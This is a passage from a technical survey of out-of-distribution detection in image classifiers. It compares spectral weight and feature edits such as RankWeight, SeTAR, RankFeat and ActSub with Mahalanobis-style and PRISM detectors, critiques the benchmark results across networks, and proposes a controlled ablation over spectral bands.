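The guarantee doesn't extend to the null space of a head. In the two-class example, the direction (1, 1, 0) is in the subspace of familiar features, but the head maps it to zero. Half of each training input's squared length lies in the null space, even though both inputs are familiar.

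The guarantee also works in only one direction, because unfamiliar features can lie inside the familiar subspace. If familiar features fill the whole space, the exact test detects nothing. A practical detector therefore keeps only the $C$ main directions found by PCA, which requires a margin for error. Let $q$ be the share of a feature vector's squared length along those directions, $\mu_C$ the smallest variance (measured from zero) among the ideal familiar directions, and $\varepsilon$ the error from treating the data as having exactly $C$ directions. An input is certain to be OOD if

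$$q < 1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{\mu_C - \varepsilon}$$

Any share below 78% is proof if the error is a tenth of $\mu_C$, but no share is low enough to be proof if the error is a third of $\mu_C$ or more.

Seleznova and colleagues conclude that a good feature space needs familiar data to occupy only a few directions and unfamiliar data to fall outside them. Neural collapse gives some support for the first requirement in the features entering the head, but they say it is unclear whether unfamiliar data consistently fall outside those directions.

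Their own detector, GradPCA, instead uses the gradient of the summed logits with respect to the last hidden layer's parameters. In well-trained networks, gradients from the same class tend to be similar, so GradPCA averages them by class and applies PCA to the averages. It scores a test input by the share of its gradient's length that lies in the resulting subspace. This requires training data but no training. The table compares its average AUROC, in percent, with that of energy and a nearest-neighbour detector.

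| Familiar data | Training | Energy | Nearest neighbour | GradPCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Pretrained on a larger dataset | 85.51 | 92.19 | 94.01 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 only | 84.26 | 83.89 | 86.04 |
| ImageNet | Pretrained on a larger dataset | 67.60 | 72.97 | 82.10 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet only | 83.85 | 61.31 | 90.22 |

GradPCA beat both in every row. Seleznova and colleagues find that detectors based on the geometry of familiar data tend to rank higher on pretrained networks, while confidence-based detectors are more competitive on networks without pretraining. The paired networks also differ in depth, so pretraining may not explain the whole difference. GradPCA still relies on unfamiliar gradients falling outside the familiar subspace, and Seleznova and colleagues acknowledge that they may not always do so.

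### How much one layer can reveal

The later layers are a reasonable place to look because Kang and colleagues saw features shrink mainly there, and Seleznova and colleagues note that the regular structure of neural collapse is weaker in earlier layers. But if the earlier layers give a familiar and an unfamiliar image the same features, no analysis of the head can tell them apart.

A single layer's spectrum can also misrepresent the network. Bae, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Shapes Spectral Structure*, analyse a simplified network in which each layer adds a linear function of its input to that input. The final features are then

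$$F = X_0\,(I + W_1)(I + W_2)\cdots(I + W_L)$$

where $X_0$ holds the inputs. The whole product determines how concentrated the features are. Suppose the inputs vary equally in every direction, and the combined layers before and after a chosen layer each stretch some directions ten times as much as others. The stable rank of the final features could then differ from that of the chosen layer's factor, $I + W_\ell$, by a factor of up to 10,000.

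### A link that changes sign

Bae and colleagues also tested whether concentrated weights mean the same thing in different networks. They measured how much accuracy 116 pretrained models lost when the data changed, for example through noise added to ImageNet photographs. The models formed 15 groups, each with its own combination of architecture, pretraining method and type of data.

In ten text models similar to BERT, the average stable rank of the layers had a correlation of +0.81 with the loss of accuracy. In 11 protein models, which also learn by filling in missing parts of a sequence, the correlation was −0.89. More concentrated weights were therefore associated with a smaller loss of accuracy in the text models but a larger loss in the protein models. The best single statistic for all 116 models had a correlation of 0.245, while choosing a statistic for each group raised the average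 strength of the correlation to 0.824.

The second figure is probably too optimistic. Bae and colleagues used the same accuracy losses to choose each group's statistic and to test it, and most groups had fewer than ten models. They also excluded several models for breaking the pattern, including DistilBERT from the text group and two small ESM-2 models from the protein group. The paper lists what appears to be the same statistic with a correlation of +0.75 for an earlier selection of protein models, so even the sign change may depend on which models are included. The number of parameters, a much simpler predictor, averaged 0.686.

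Predictions made in advance are stronger evidence. Bae and colleagues recorded the expected direction for three new families of models before testing them, and all three predictions were correct. One family had 11 models, but the other two had only two each, so a guess for either would have been right half the time. In one of those pairs, the larger model, which the method had labelled fragile, turned out to be the more robust.

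Changing the spectrum had mixed effects. Keeping only the 64 largest components of the features reduced the loss of accuracy by 24%, but it also lowered the models' accuracy on familiar data to 87.5% of its original level, so they had less accuracy to lose. Bae and colleagues also applied SeTAR to four BERT-type models, where it reduced the loss by 5.5 percentage points on average but increased it in three of the four.

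The study measures accuracy, which is different from detection. A model can misclassify many changed inputs and still give them recognisably low scores, or classify them well while giving them scores similar to those of unchanged inputs.

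## Which singular directions separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs

RankWeight deletes the largest component of a weight matrix, SeTAR deletes some of the smallest, and both papers report that the edited network misses fewer outliers. A layer with only two singular values is enough to show how both edits could work, even though the results seem contradictory.

### One head, three kinds of outlier

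The example layer with singular values 3 and 1 can serve as the head of a two-class network. It triples the first feature, leaves the second unchanged and discards the third. In this example, familiar inputs resemble F, and A, B and C are outliers. All the numbers are invented.

| Input | Features | Energy | Energy, largest deleted | Energy, smallest deleted | Row-space share $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
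| F (familiar) | (2, 3, 0.2) | 6.05 | 3.05 | 6.00 | 0.998 |
| A | (2, 3, 3) | 6.05 | 3.05 | 6.00 | 0.769 |
| B | (2.1, 0, 0.2) | 6.30 | 0.69 | 6.30 | 0.995 |
| C | (0.5, 6.5, 0.2) | 6.51 | 6.50 | 1.70 | 1.000 |

With the head unedited, the energy score misses all three outliers. A has the same logits as F, and B and C score higher than F.

Deleting the largest component sets the first logit to zero. B's energy falls to 0.69, well below F's, so a detector would flag B. But C keeps almost all its energy while F loses half, so C looks far more familiar than F. Deleting the smallest component instead would let a detector flag C, but it leaves B's energy above F's. Neither deletion separates A from F, because A and F differ only in the feature that doesn't affect the head's output. The row-space share $R$ separates A from F, but it is nearly the same for F, B and C.

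B is only slightly larger than F along the first direction (2.1 against 2), but deleting that direction distinguishes B from F because B has no component along the others. Deleting a direction can therefore separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs even when they are about equal along it, so measuring each direction separately isn't enough.

The head and its SVD are the same in every row of the table, but the component to delete depends on the outliers, so a user couldn't determine it from the weights alone. Someone with stored familiar inputs could detect all three outliers by distance, since A, B and C lie 2.8, 3.0 and 3.8 away from F. Rejecting any input that fails at least one of the three weight-based tests would also work here. But if each test wrongly rejects 5% of familiar inputs, together they could wrongly reject up to 15%.

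### SeTAR's search on the largest components

Li and colleagues compared both ends of the spectrum by rerunning SeTAR's search with the largest components, and then with random ones, in place of the smallest. The table gives FPR95, then AUROC, in percent.

| Familiar data and score | Unedited | Largest | Random | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, MCM | 43.09 / 90.74 | 43.09 / 90.74 | 43.09 / 90.74 | 40.24 / 91.05 |
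| ImageNet, GL-MCM | 35.29 / 90.86 | 35.29 / 90.86 | 35.29 / 90.86 | 33.12 / 91.32 |
| Pascal-VOC, MCM | 37.24 / 92.98 | 38.20 / 92.44 | 35.57 / 93.09 | 32.46 / 93.74 |
| Pascal-VOC, GL-MCM | 29.44 / 93.88 | 25.36 / 93.67 | 26.20 / 94.66 | 23.86 / 94.87 |

On ImageNet, the results for the largest and random components match the unedited model to the last digit. The search can leave every matrix unchanged, so it almost certainly returned the original model because no cut lowered its loss. If so, the ImageNet rows don't show how deleting large components affects detection.

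The loss also biases the search against cutting large components. Most of the loss measures how well CLIP classifies familiar images, so the search will usually reject a cut that damages classification, even if it damages the scores of outliers more. RankWeight depends on that trade-off. The smallest cut allowed is 5%, or 38 of the 768 components in an image layer, so the search never tried deleting only the largest one.

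The Pascal-VOC rows are more informative because the search did delete components there. With MCM, deleting large components made detection worse, and random deletion achieved about a third of the gain from deleting small ones. More than 80% of the improvement from random deletion came from one outlier set, Textures. The one-third estimate uses 35.56%, the average of the random-deletion results for the six outlier sets. The paper's summary table prints 33.57%, which would be three quarters of the gain, but this looks like a misprint because it doesn't match that average.

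With GL-MCM, deleting large components lowered the FPR95 by 4.1 points on average, compared with 5.6 for small ones. Deleting large components gave better results on four of the six outlier sets, namely iNaturalist, SUN, Places and COCO (a collection of everyday scenes). Deleting small components had the better average because of Textures, where the FPR95 was 20.35%, compared with 38.53% after deleting large ones. Without Textures, the averages would be 22.7% for large components and 24.6% for small ones.

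Deleting small components, however, gave the higher AUROC on all six sets. It therefore worked better overall in this experiment, but the FPR95 ranking depends on one collection of close-up textures. Random deletion also helped on Pascal-VOC, so part of SeTAR's gain there may come from searching over many possible cuts, regardless of which components they remove.

### Removing more than one feature component

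Song and colleagues tested how many components to remove from feature maps rather than weights. They applied RankFeat to ResNetv2-101 after Block 4 and subtracted the one, two or three largest components of each image's feature map. They also tried keeping only the largest component.

| Feature map | Average | Textures | Places | SUN | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 71.03 / 82.74 | 80.87 / 75.79 | 73.02 / 81.37 | 65.33 / 85.32 | 64.91 / 88.48 |
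| Largest removed | 39.69 / 87.84 | 46.06 / 89.33 | 38.26 / 88.34 | 27.88 / 92.18 | 46.54 / 81.49 |
| Largest two removed | 57.92 / 87.51 | 76.86 / 81.37 | 56.23 / 88.38 | 48.55 / 90.99 | 50.04 / 89.30 |
| Largest three removed | 61.94 / 86.17 | 86.95 / 74.57 | 56.63 / 88.81 | 48.97 / 91.26 | 55.19 / 90.03 |
| Only the largest kept | 58.49 / 86.30 | 49.42 / 88.86 | 72.42 / 79.79 | 62.63 / 84.62 | 48.97 / 91.93 |

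Removing a second component raised the average FPR95 from 39.69% to 57.92%, and removing a third raised it to 61.94%. Song and colleagues think this confirms that only the largest singular value differs much between familiar and unfamiliar images.

The AUROCs support this less clearly. Removing a second component lowered the average by only 0.33 points, and on iNaturalist and Places the AUROC was highest with three components removed. The two metrics may disagree because FPR95 depends on the lowest-scoring 5% of familiar images. If the scores of some familiar images depend heavily on the second and third components, removing those components lowers these scores and therefore the threshold, which lets more outliers through. The AUROC would change much less.

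In the last row, keeping only the largest component lowered the average FPR95 to 58.49%, from 71.03% with unmodified features. This is harder to reconcile with the idea that the largest component is a source of false confidence, because keeping it alone should then have made detection worse. On Textures, keeping only the largest component worked almost as well as removing it. The largest component and the rest of the feature map both seem to contain information about whether an image is familiar, but the energy of the whole map reflects that information poorly.

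This is at best indirect evidence about weights, because each image has its own largest feature component. The RankWeight tests removed only one component per layer.

### Scoring principal and residual features separately

Newer detectors avoid choosing between the two ends by scoring both. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* proposes D-KNN, a training-free detector that takes its directions from familiar features and not from the weights. It works as follows:

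1. Scale the training features to length one and use PCA to split them into a principal part, with the directions of highest variance, and a residual part. The principal part has nine directions for CIFAR-10. For CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, it has enough to cover 95% of the variance.
2. In each part, measure how far a test image is from its $k$-th nearest training image.
3. Standardise both distances by their mean and standard deviation on familiar data, and average them.

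The third step matters because the principal part would otherwise dominate the combined distance. Suppose familiar images have typical distances of 1.0 in the principal part and 0.05 in the residual, with a standard deviation of 0.01 in the residual. An outlier with a normal principal distance but a residual distance of 0.10 is five standard deviations above the typical residual. Yet its combined distance is about 1.005, compared with 1.001 for a familiar image, a difference that would be almost impossible to notice.

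On a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-100, D-KNN reduced the average FPR95 of an ordinary nearest-neighbour detector from 36.8% to 26.7%. The rate fell most on handwritten digits, from 31.3% to 2.3%. Plain energy missed only 0.01% of the digits on the same network, although the paper presents such simple images as a blind spot of existing detectors. On a DenseNet, D-KNN missed more of the digits than the ordinary nearest-neighbour detector did, 5.5% compared with 1.6%.

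The ImageNet results are also mixed. On ResNet-50, D-KNN improved the average FPR95 from 57.1% to 54.6% and the AUROC from 83.9% to 85.2%. The paper calls this FPR95 the best average, but its table lists 53.6% for ReAct. Most of the improvement came from iNaturalist, where FPR95 fell from 62.6% to 47.0%. FPR95 rose from 64.9% to 74.5% on ImageNet-O and from 11.9% to 15.9% on Textures. The Textures result fits poorly with the paper's explanation that the residual should help detect simple images, including texture patterns.

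The paper also tested different weights for the two parts. Performance peaked in the middle of the range, so each part adds something the other lacks. The best weight on the principal part was 0.4 to 0.6 for CIFAR-10 and 0.5 to 0.7 for ImageNet. The text says the ImageNet optimum favours the residual, but in the paper's formula the weight multiplies the principal score.

According to a theorem in the paper, the detection error vanishes as the scores of familiar images become more concentrated. The theorem assumes that unfamiliar images have a higher average distance by some fixed amount, which is the point in dispute. The proof bounds only the share of familiar images that the detector rejects. The share of unfamiliar images that the detector misses could stay large if their distances vary widely around their average.

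Two other papers make opposite choices about which part to measure. *MaRS* (2026) works with residuals and reports that unfamiliar images deviate mostly along the residuals' low-variance directions. In a test on two sets of medical microscope images, the ratio of unfamiliar to familiar deviation was 1.64 times as large in the low-variance directions as in the high-variance ones. *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026), which is about near-OOD inputs, discards the residual. It projects a feature vector onto the directions in which the predicted class concentrates its activations, then measures how unusual the coordinates are for that class.

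Both methods divide each deviation by the normal variation along its direction, so a small shift counts heavily where familiar data barely vary. One method finds these low-variation directions outside the main subspace, while the other finds them inside the subspace of one class.

None of this shows which *weight* components to delete. Zöngür and colleagues found on ResNet-50 that features of familiar inputs can vary a lot along the weakest direction the head uses, so a small singular value doesn't imply low variance.

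### How both deletions could help

RankWeight cuts the largest singular component from the last layer before the head, whereas SeTAR, in its main experiments, cuts the smallest components from the up matrices throughout CLIP's two transformers. The largest component of a late layer could well produce false confidence while the smallest components of earlier layers respond to irrelevant variation.

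*Rank-1 Weight-Corrected Trainable Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Detection* provides the best evidence that the layer matters. Its method requires training. It mixes saved copies of a network from different points in training and learns how much of each to use. It also learns a separate coefficient for the largest component of each chosen layer. The familiar data were CIFAR-100, the outliers were images of house numbers, and the baseline was the same mixing without the extra coefficients.

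On a ResNet-50, adjusting the largest component of the head improved the FPR95 of the energy score from 79.80% to 68.28%, while adjusting the largest component of every convolutional layer worsened it to 86.14%. These results suggest that a rule about the largest component in one layer shouldn't be extended to the others. The gain from adjusting the head doesn't prove that shrinking its largest component helps, because the coefficients can either shrink or enlarge a component.

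RankWeight also deletes fewer components than SeTAR, removing one of at most 512 in ResNetv2-101 while a single SeTAR cut removes dozens. RankFeat's results after one, two and three removals show that, at least in feature maps, an effect can fade quickly as more components are removed.

The choice of score could also matter. RankWeight normally uses an energy score, while MCM uses a softmax score, which is unaffected by adding the same amount to every logit. If the largest component shifts all logits equally, and the shift is larger for outliers than for familiar images, deleting that component helps an energy-based detector but has no effect on a softmax-based one.

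The weight-averaging study found a much larger split between scores. With the head's largest component adjusted, energy's AUROC on house numbers rose from 83.5% to 88.4%. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far features are from the class averages relative to their normal variation, fell from 84.1% to 66.3%. The paper doesn't establish why. Training also relearns the mix of all the weights, which changes the features, so the fall may have little to do with the adjusted component.

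SeTAR uses labelled familiar images to choose its cuts and can make none, while RankWeight makes the same deletion regardless of the data. An edit chosen by search has an advantage over a fixed one even if the components available to it aren't special. The random deletions on Pascal-VOC suggest that this advantage is real, but the paper reports no spread for them, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

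### The missing comparison

A direct test would keep the network, layer, score and outliers fixed and change only which part of the spectrum is removed. Staats and colleagues removed different parts of the spectrum in language models, but they measured text prediction and accuracy rather than outlier detection. The smallest tenth of the singular values was important in some of their tests, which is a reason to try every band and not only the largest components.

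For a band $B$ of components, the edited matrix is

$$W_{-B} = W - \sum_{i \in B} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

For a ResNet-50 head, the bands could be ten groups of 100 components, with the largest component also tested alone. The experimenter would delete one band, compute energy and softmax confidence for every image, and restore the weights before deleting the next band. The test would involve no search, and the outliers would include both near-OOD and far-OOD sets. Repeating the test on the last layer before the head would cover the matrix that RankWeight edits.

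Bands with the same number of components don't disturb the network equally, so the test also needs a measure of the damage to familiar images:

$$D(B) = \sum_{i \in B} \sigma_i^2\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[(v_i^\top h)^2\big]$$

$D$ is the average squared change in the layer's output on familiar data. For input F in the example, it is 36 for the larger component and 9 for the smaller, so comparing the two deletions directly would confuse the effect of direction with the effect of the size of the change. One remedy is to shrink each band instead of deleting it, by an amount chosen to give every band the same $D$. A control would shrink random directions to give the same $D$. If the control improved detection as much as the best band did, the gain would come from disturbing the network and not from any particular direction.

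This experiment would take little compute because it needs only one SVD per layer and about a dozen edits, whereas SeTAR's search tries 192. Existing ablations, such as Wang and colleagues' test of ClaFR's one setting, cover only parts of it.

Results should be reported separately for each outlier set. In the four-input example, an average over A, B and C would hide that each test catches a different outlier. In SeTAR's comparison, Textures alone changed the FPR95 ranking.

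## How well the detectors hold on other networks and harder outliers

Most results for detectors based on weight spectra come from the papers that proposed them, and few other researchers have tested them. The tests show that results can change drastically with the network, its training or the outliers.

### Removing the largest component on a ResNet-50

RankFeat, which deletes the largest component of each image's feature map, reduced energy's FPR95 by more than 30 points on ResNetv2-101, but it performs close to chance on a standard ResNet-50. Zöngür and colleagues report that on OpenOOD, a public benchmark, RankFeat had an AUROC of 50.99% on near-OOD data and 53.93% on far-OOD data, compared with 75.89% and 89.47% for plain energy.

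RankFeat still had some success on Textures, with an AUROC of 70.90%, but on iNaturalist its AUROC was 40.06%, which is worse than chance. In the original tests on ResNetv2-101, its AUROC was above 80% on both of these outlier sets. The outliers therefore can't explain the drop, so it must come from the network or the implementation.

RankFeat edits features, so its failure doesn't show that editing weights would also fail. *Rank-1 Weight-Corrected Trainable Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Detection* tests RankWeight on a ResNet-50 trained and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. Each table cell gives FPR95, then AUROC, both in percent.

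| Outliers | Energy | RankWeight |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 79.72 / 84.8 | 84.32 / 77.8 |
| Textures | 84.57 / 76.9 | 92.87 / 65.3 |
| Places | 84.49 / 75.0 | 87.61 / 71.6 |

RankWeight was worse than energy on both measures for all three outlier sets. The study also compared them on five other versions of the network, which differed in the final stage of training and in whether training included outliers. Across all six versions, energy had the higher AUROC in 17 of 18 comparisons.

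Song and colleagues had found a large gain from RankWeight on another CIFAR-100 network, ResNet-56, but the energy score alone had an average AUROC of only 63.37% there. Perhaps the deletion helps mainly when energy works poorly on its own. The new study doesn't specify which layer its RankWeight baseline edits, so the baseline may not match the original method exactly.

### Learning how much of the component to keep

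The weight-averaging study's own method mixes saved copies of the network and learns how much of the largest component to keep. Let $\theta_m$ be all the weights of copy $m$, and let $r_m$ contain the largest component of each chosen layer, with zeros everywhere else. The final network is

$$\theta^* = \sum_m \alpha_m(\theta_m - r_m) + \sum_m (\alpha_m-\beta_m)\,r_m$$

The coefficient $\alpha_m$ scales most of the weights, while $\alpha_m-\beta_m$ scales the largest components. With a single copy and $\alpha = 1$, setting $\beta = 1$ deletes the component, as RankWeight does. Setting $\beta = 0.3$ keeps 70% of it, and $\beta = -0.2$ enlarges it by 20%.

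Gradient descent finds the coefficients by minimizing the ordinary classification loss on labelled familiar images. At each step, the method computes the gradient for all the weights but changes them only along combinations of the saved copies and their largest components. This takes 50 extra passes through the training data, so the method isn't training-free. The loss uses no unfamiliar images, so any improvement in detection is a by-product of better classification. Accuracy rose from 73.94% with ordinary fine-tuning to 75.04%.

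The correction worked best on the classification head, where it lowered the energy score's FPR95 on house numbers by more than 11 points compared with uncorrected averaging. Correcting the last group of convolutional layers lowered it by about 8 points, and correcting the group before that barely changed it. This supports focusing on layers near the end of the network, although the comparison covers only one network and one outlier set.

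Ordinary fine-tuning is a more useful baseline than uncorrected averaging because it is what most users would otherwise do. Compared with fine-tuning, correcting the head raised the energy detector's AUROC on house numbers from 84.8% to 88.4% but lowered it on Textures from 76.9% to 76.2%. On VGG16, the older convolutional network, the AUROC on Places fell from 73.8% to 70.4%.

After the correction, deleting the largest component did less harm. RankWeight's AUROC on house numbers was 88.3%, almost the same as energy's, and its FPR95 was lower, at 63.00%. This may be because training had already shrunk the component, but the paper doesn't report the learned coefficients, which would show whether it had.

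### ActSub on MobileNet and a vision transformer

ActSub splits a feature vector into two parts. It compares the part that the head barely uses with stored training examples, and scores the rest with activation shaping and energy. On ResNet-50, the comparison alone averaged an AUROC of 89.90%. On MobileNetV2, Zöngür and colleagues found that it fell to 76.20%, below energy's 84.91%. It still worked on Textures (96.42%), but got no more than 73.12% on iNaturalist, SUN or Places.

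The combined detector had an AUROC of 95.37% on MobileNetV2. The decisive part alone had 95.00%, so the stored examples added little to AUROC. They lowered the average FPR95 from 23.68% to 21.70%, but only because it fell on Textures. It rose slightly on the other three sets.

The comparison also had a low weight here, with an exponent $\lambda$ of 0.5. Using the ResNet-50 value of 2 would have given this unreliable score much more influence.

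The vision transformer ViT-B/16 is a harder case because SCALE, the activation-shaping method in ActSub, works badly on it. The table shows AUROC for near-OOD data first, then for far-OOD data.

| Detector | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| SCALE | 81.36 / 96.53 | 59.03 / 75.22 |
| ActSub with SCALE | 84.24 / 96.96 | 77.12 / 90.64 |
| ActSub with GEN | 77.81 / 95.90 | 78.45 / 91.62 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 76.99 / 86.38 | 80.09 / 92.60 |

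GEN computes a score from the softmax probabilities. The relative Mahalanobis distance is the distance from an image's features to the nearest class average, minus their distance to the average of all familiar images. The relative distance had the best AUROCs of the four on the transformer without decomposing the weights, but the worst on ResNet-50, so the choice between it and ActSub depends on the network.

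### Near-OOD inputs

ActSub's near-OOD AUROC of 84.24% on ResNet-50 is the highest among the ImageNet detectors that use weight directions, but its FPR95 was 52.60%, so it accepted more than half of the near-OOD images.

SeTAR, which deletes small components from CLIP, was much less successful, raising AUROC on the near-OOD set SSB-Hard only from 63.88% to 64.20% in tests by Li and colleagues. This is 20 points below ActSub's result, but the two are not directly comparable. ActSub's figure averages SSB-Hard with NINCO, which is easier for many detectors. CLIP also classifies images by comparing them with class names, while ActSub's ResNet-50 was trained on labelled ImageNet images. Plain energy on that ResNet-50 has an AUROC of 72.08% on SSB-Hard, about eight points above SeTAR.

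Comparing each method with its own baseline removes some of these differences. SeTAR gained 0.32 points over MCM, the unedited score. ActSub's gain depends heavily on the baseline, at 2.88 points over SCALE, which is one of its components, and 8.35 over energy. ActSub also uses far more in-distribution data than SeTAR. It stores about 128,000 training images, while SeTAR uses 1,000 images for its search.

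Weights-only detectors have been tested less on near-OOD images. ClaFR missed slightly more of these images than the energy score did when the familiar data were CIFAR-100 and the outliers were CIFAR-10. Neither the original RankWeight tests on ImageNet nor the weight-averaging study included standard near-OOD sets.

### The same architecture with different training

Two networks with the same architecture and training images can need different detectors. Krumpl and colleagues tested detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50 and measured how much of the variation in AUROC each factor explained. The type of outlier explained 34%. The match between detector and network explained another 21%, more than the choice of either one alone. Without the near-OOD sets, on which most detectors struggled, that share rose to 33%.

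None of the 21 detectors in the study decomposes weights, but two of them, SCALE and energy, are used within methods that do. SCALE had the best average rank, but its results varied widely and were best on networks trained in the original way. Newer training methods often blend two images and their labels. Krumpl and colleagues found that such training compresses the features and narrows the range of the largest logits, which can remove the patterns SCALE relies on. GRAM, which compares correlations between features with those of familiar data, was more consistent.

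Classification accuracy is a poor guide to how well a network detects outliers. Average detection improved with accuracy up to about 76%, the level of the original ResNet-50, and then declined slightly. Confidence scores are also poor at distinguishing unfamiliar images from hard familiar ones. Softmax confidence separated unfamiliar images from correctly classified familiar images with an AUROC of 90.72%, but the AUROC fell to 67.70% when the familiar images were ones the network had misclassified.

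Results from two papers show how large the effect can be. Zöngür and colleagues report an average AUROC of 86.17% for energy and 55.47% for Mahalanobis distance on their ResNet-50. In the paper that introduced PRISM, Krumpl and colleagues report nearly the reverse for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with 41.68% for energy and 89.83% for Mahalanobis distance.

The PRISM paper also tests images that look nothing like ImageNet, but these can't account for the whole difference. Its average gives equal weight to near-OOD images, far-OOD images and these. If energy had the near-OOD and far-OOD AUROCs that Zöngür and colleagues found, its average would be 55% even with an AUROC of zero on the images unlike ImageNet. The two papers probably used differently trained copies of the network.

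Energy can fail like this when the logits are small. Suppose a familiar image gets a logit of 6 for one of 1,000 classes and −1 for the rest, while an unfamiliar image gets 0 for every class. Their energy scores are 6.65 and 6.91, so the unfamiliar image looks more familiar, because the other 999 logits together outweigh the difference in the largest one. In the PRISM paper's ImageNet test, scoring images by their largest logit gave an AUROC of 70.21%, far better than energy's. RankWeight normally uses an energy score after its edit, so it could still detect outliers poorly on such a network even if the edit removes a real source of false confidence.

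### Training on images from a single domain

ImageNet covers many kinds of scene, but a medical or industrial classifier may train on images from a single instrument. *Beyond the Class Subspace* argues that such training makes a network insensitive to changes of domain, because classifying the images doesn't require it to represent what all the classes have in common. For example, if every image shows stained tissue, the stained look doesn't help tell one tissue type from another.

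The paper illustrates the idea with a linear model of two classes, labelled $y = \pm 1$:

$$x = y\,a + s, \qquad z = Ax$$

Here $a$ is the direction that separates the classes, $s$ is everything unrelated to the label, and $A$ turns the input into features. The best $A$ ignores directions perpendicular to $a$, because responding to them would increase the penalty on large weights without improving classification. An outlier that differs from a familiar image only along those directions gets the same features, so no detector that uses only these features can distinguish the two.

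Real networks approach this collapse to different degrees. The paper measures it with the effective rank,

$$r_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i q_i \log q_i\Big)$$

where $q_i$ is the share of the features' variance along principal direction $i$. Three equal shares give an effective rank of 3, while shares of 98%, 1% and 1% give about 1.1. On six of eight single-domain datasets, the effective rank of a ResNet-50 was close to the number of classes, although the network had 2,048 features. The other two datasets, photographs of rocks and of rubbish, had much higher ranks because images within a class varied a lot.

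The next table shows results averaged over all eight datasets. The paper reverses the usual definition of FPR95, so these figures give the percentage of familiar images that the detector wrongly rejects when it catches 95% of outliers, and lower is still better.

| Features and score | Images from other domains | Unknown classes from the same domain |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, energy | 52.69 | 73.92 |
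| ResNet-50, nearest neighbour | 34.98 | 70.28 |
| ResNet-50, Mahalanobis | 25.55 | 70.12 |
| DINOv2, Mahalanobis | 1.09 | 81.21 |

The small version of DINOv2, an image network trained on varied images without class labels, detects images from other domains almost perfectly but does worse than the ResNet-50 on unknown classes from the same domain. The paper's remedy trains the ResNet-50 to also predict the parts of DINOv2's features that don't separate the classes. This lowered the Mahalanobis false-alarm rate from 25.55% to 13.94% on other domains and from 70.12% to 59.07% within the same domain.

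The paper's theorems are less conclusive than its experiments. They show that scores for familiar and unfamiliar images differ only slightly if both kinds have little feature length outside the class subspace. But a small difference is enough for detection if the scores of familiar images vary even less. In 38 of 40 tests of ordinarily trained networks, outliers had more length outside that subspace on average. Training doesn't include outliers, so the theorems also have to assume that outliers collapse.

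So it is unclear how well null-space detectors would work on such networks. A head with six classes and 2,048 features ignores at least 2,042 directions, but a collapsed network would put little of any image's features there. Suppose the part of the features that the head uses has length 1, and the part it ignores has length 0.05 for a familiar image and 0.08 for an outlier. The row-space share $R$ is then 0.999 for the familiar image and 0.997 for the outlier. Whether this difference is enough to separate them depends on how much $R$ varies among familiar images. The paper doesn't test $R$ or ClaFR, and its subspace comes from the features rather than the weights.

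### What predicts whether a detector will work

If the best detector depends on the network, it would be useful to predict from familiar images alone which one will work. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* relates the ranking of detectors to neural collapse, in which features gather tightly around their class averages. On a VGG-13 trained from scratch on 200 classes, which came close to this pattern, detectors that compare an image with class averages or nearby examples were among the best against less similar outliers. A fine-tuned vision transformer was less collapsed, and GradNorm and a nonlinear form of PCA were more reliable on it.

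The study concludes that the learned features matter more than the scoring formula. But it compared only these two types of network, which also differ in architecture and pretraining, so collapse may not be why the rankings differ.

Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, use two properties of the features of familiar inputs to predict how well Mahalanobis distance detects outliers. The first, $m$, estimates how many independent directions the features vary in around a typical point. The second, $|s|$, measures how steeply the variance within classes falls from the main directions to the minor ones. Across many pretrained networks, detection tended to be better when the product $m|s|$ was lower.

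Janiak and colleagues also use the product to choose how to rescale features before computing the distance. They divide each feature vector by its length raised to a power $\beta$, so $\beta = 0$ changes nothing and $\beta = 1$ gives every vector length one. The best $\beta$ varied between networks, and choosing it from familiar data usually worked better than fixing it at 0 or 1. ClaFR always scales features to length one, which may therefore not suit every network.

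The directions that matter for detection varied between networks. Some networks needed only a few high-variance directions to detect outliers well, while others needed most of the spectrum. One transformer did best using mainly low-variance directions. These directions come from features rather than weights, but the result makes it less surprising that researchers disagree about which weight components to use. No comparable predictor exists for weight-based detectors. Testing one would require measuring the spectra of many networks and checking whether the spectra predict the gain from each edit.

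### Detectors fitted to familiar features

Mahalanobis distance is the main alternative when familiar data are available. A common version computes the average feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how features vary around those averages. The distance to the nearest class is

$$D(z) = \min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c)$$

Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ divides the squared deviation in each direction by the normal variance in that direction. If features have standard deviations of 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, a shift of 1 adds 0.01 to the distance in the first direction and 100 in the second. Unlike a weight spectrum, $\Sigma^{-1}$ directly reflects how the features of familiar images normally vary.

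In the PRISM paper, Krumpl and colleagues compare detectors on natural, medical and industrial images. The table gives average AUROC. MDS++ scales features to length one and then computes Mahalanobis distance. PRISM combines such a distance with a PCA residual, using features from many layers.

| Detector | Natural | Medical | Industrial | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 70.06 | 55.10 | 67.26 | 64.14 |
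| SCALE | 77.70 | 66.52 | 75.54 | 73.25 |
| Mahalanobis | 80.77 | 83.51 | 95.31 | 86.53 |
| MDS++ | 87.16 | 84.09 | 96.12 | 89.13 |
| PRISM | 90.36 | 94.86 | 96.56 | 93.92 |

The detectors fitted to familiar features did much better outside natural images. One reason may be that the most useful layer varies by dataset. Krumpl and colleagues used outliers to learn how much weight to give each layer, and found that early layers mattered most for some medical images and later layers for ImageNet. A detector that uses only the head would miss information that only the early layers contain.

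Mahalanobis distance also performs poorly in some settings. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, its AUROC was 63.83%, compared with 81.01% for energy. On the industrial images, its AUROC fell from 95.31% with a ResNet-18 to 79.01% with a small transformer.

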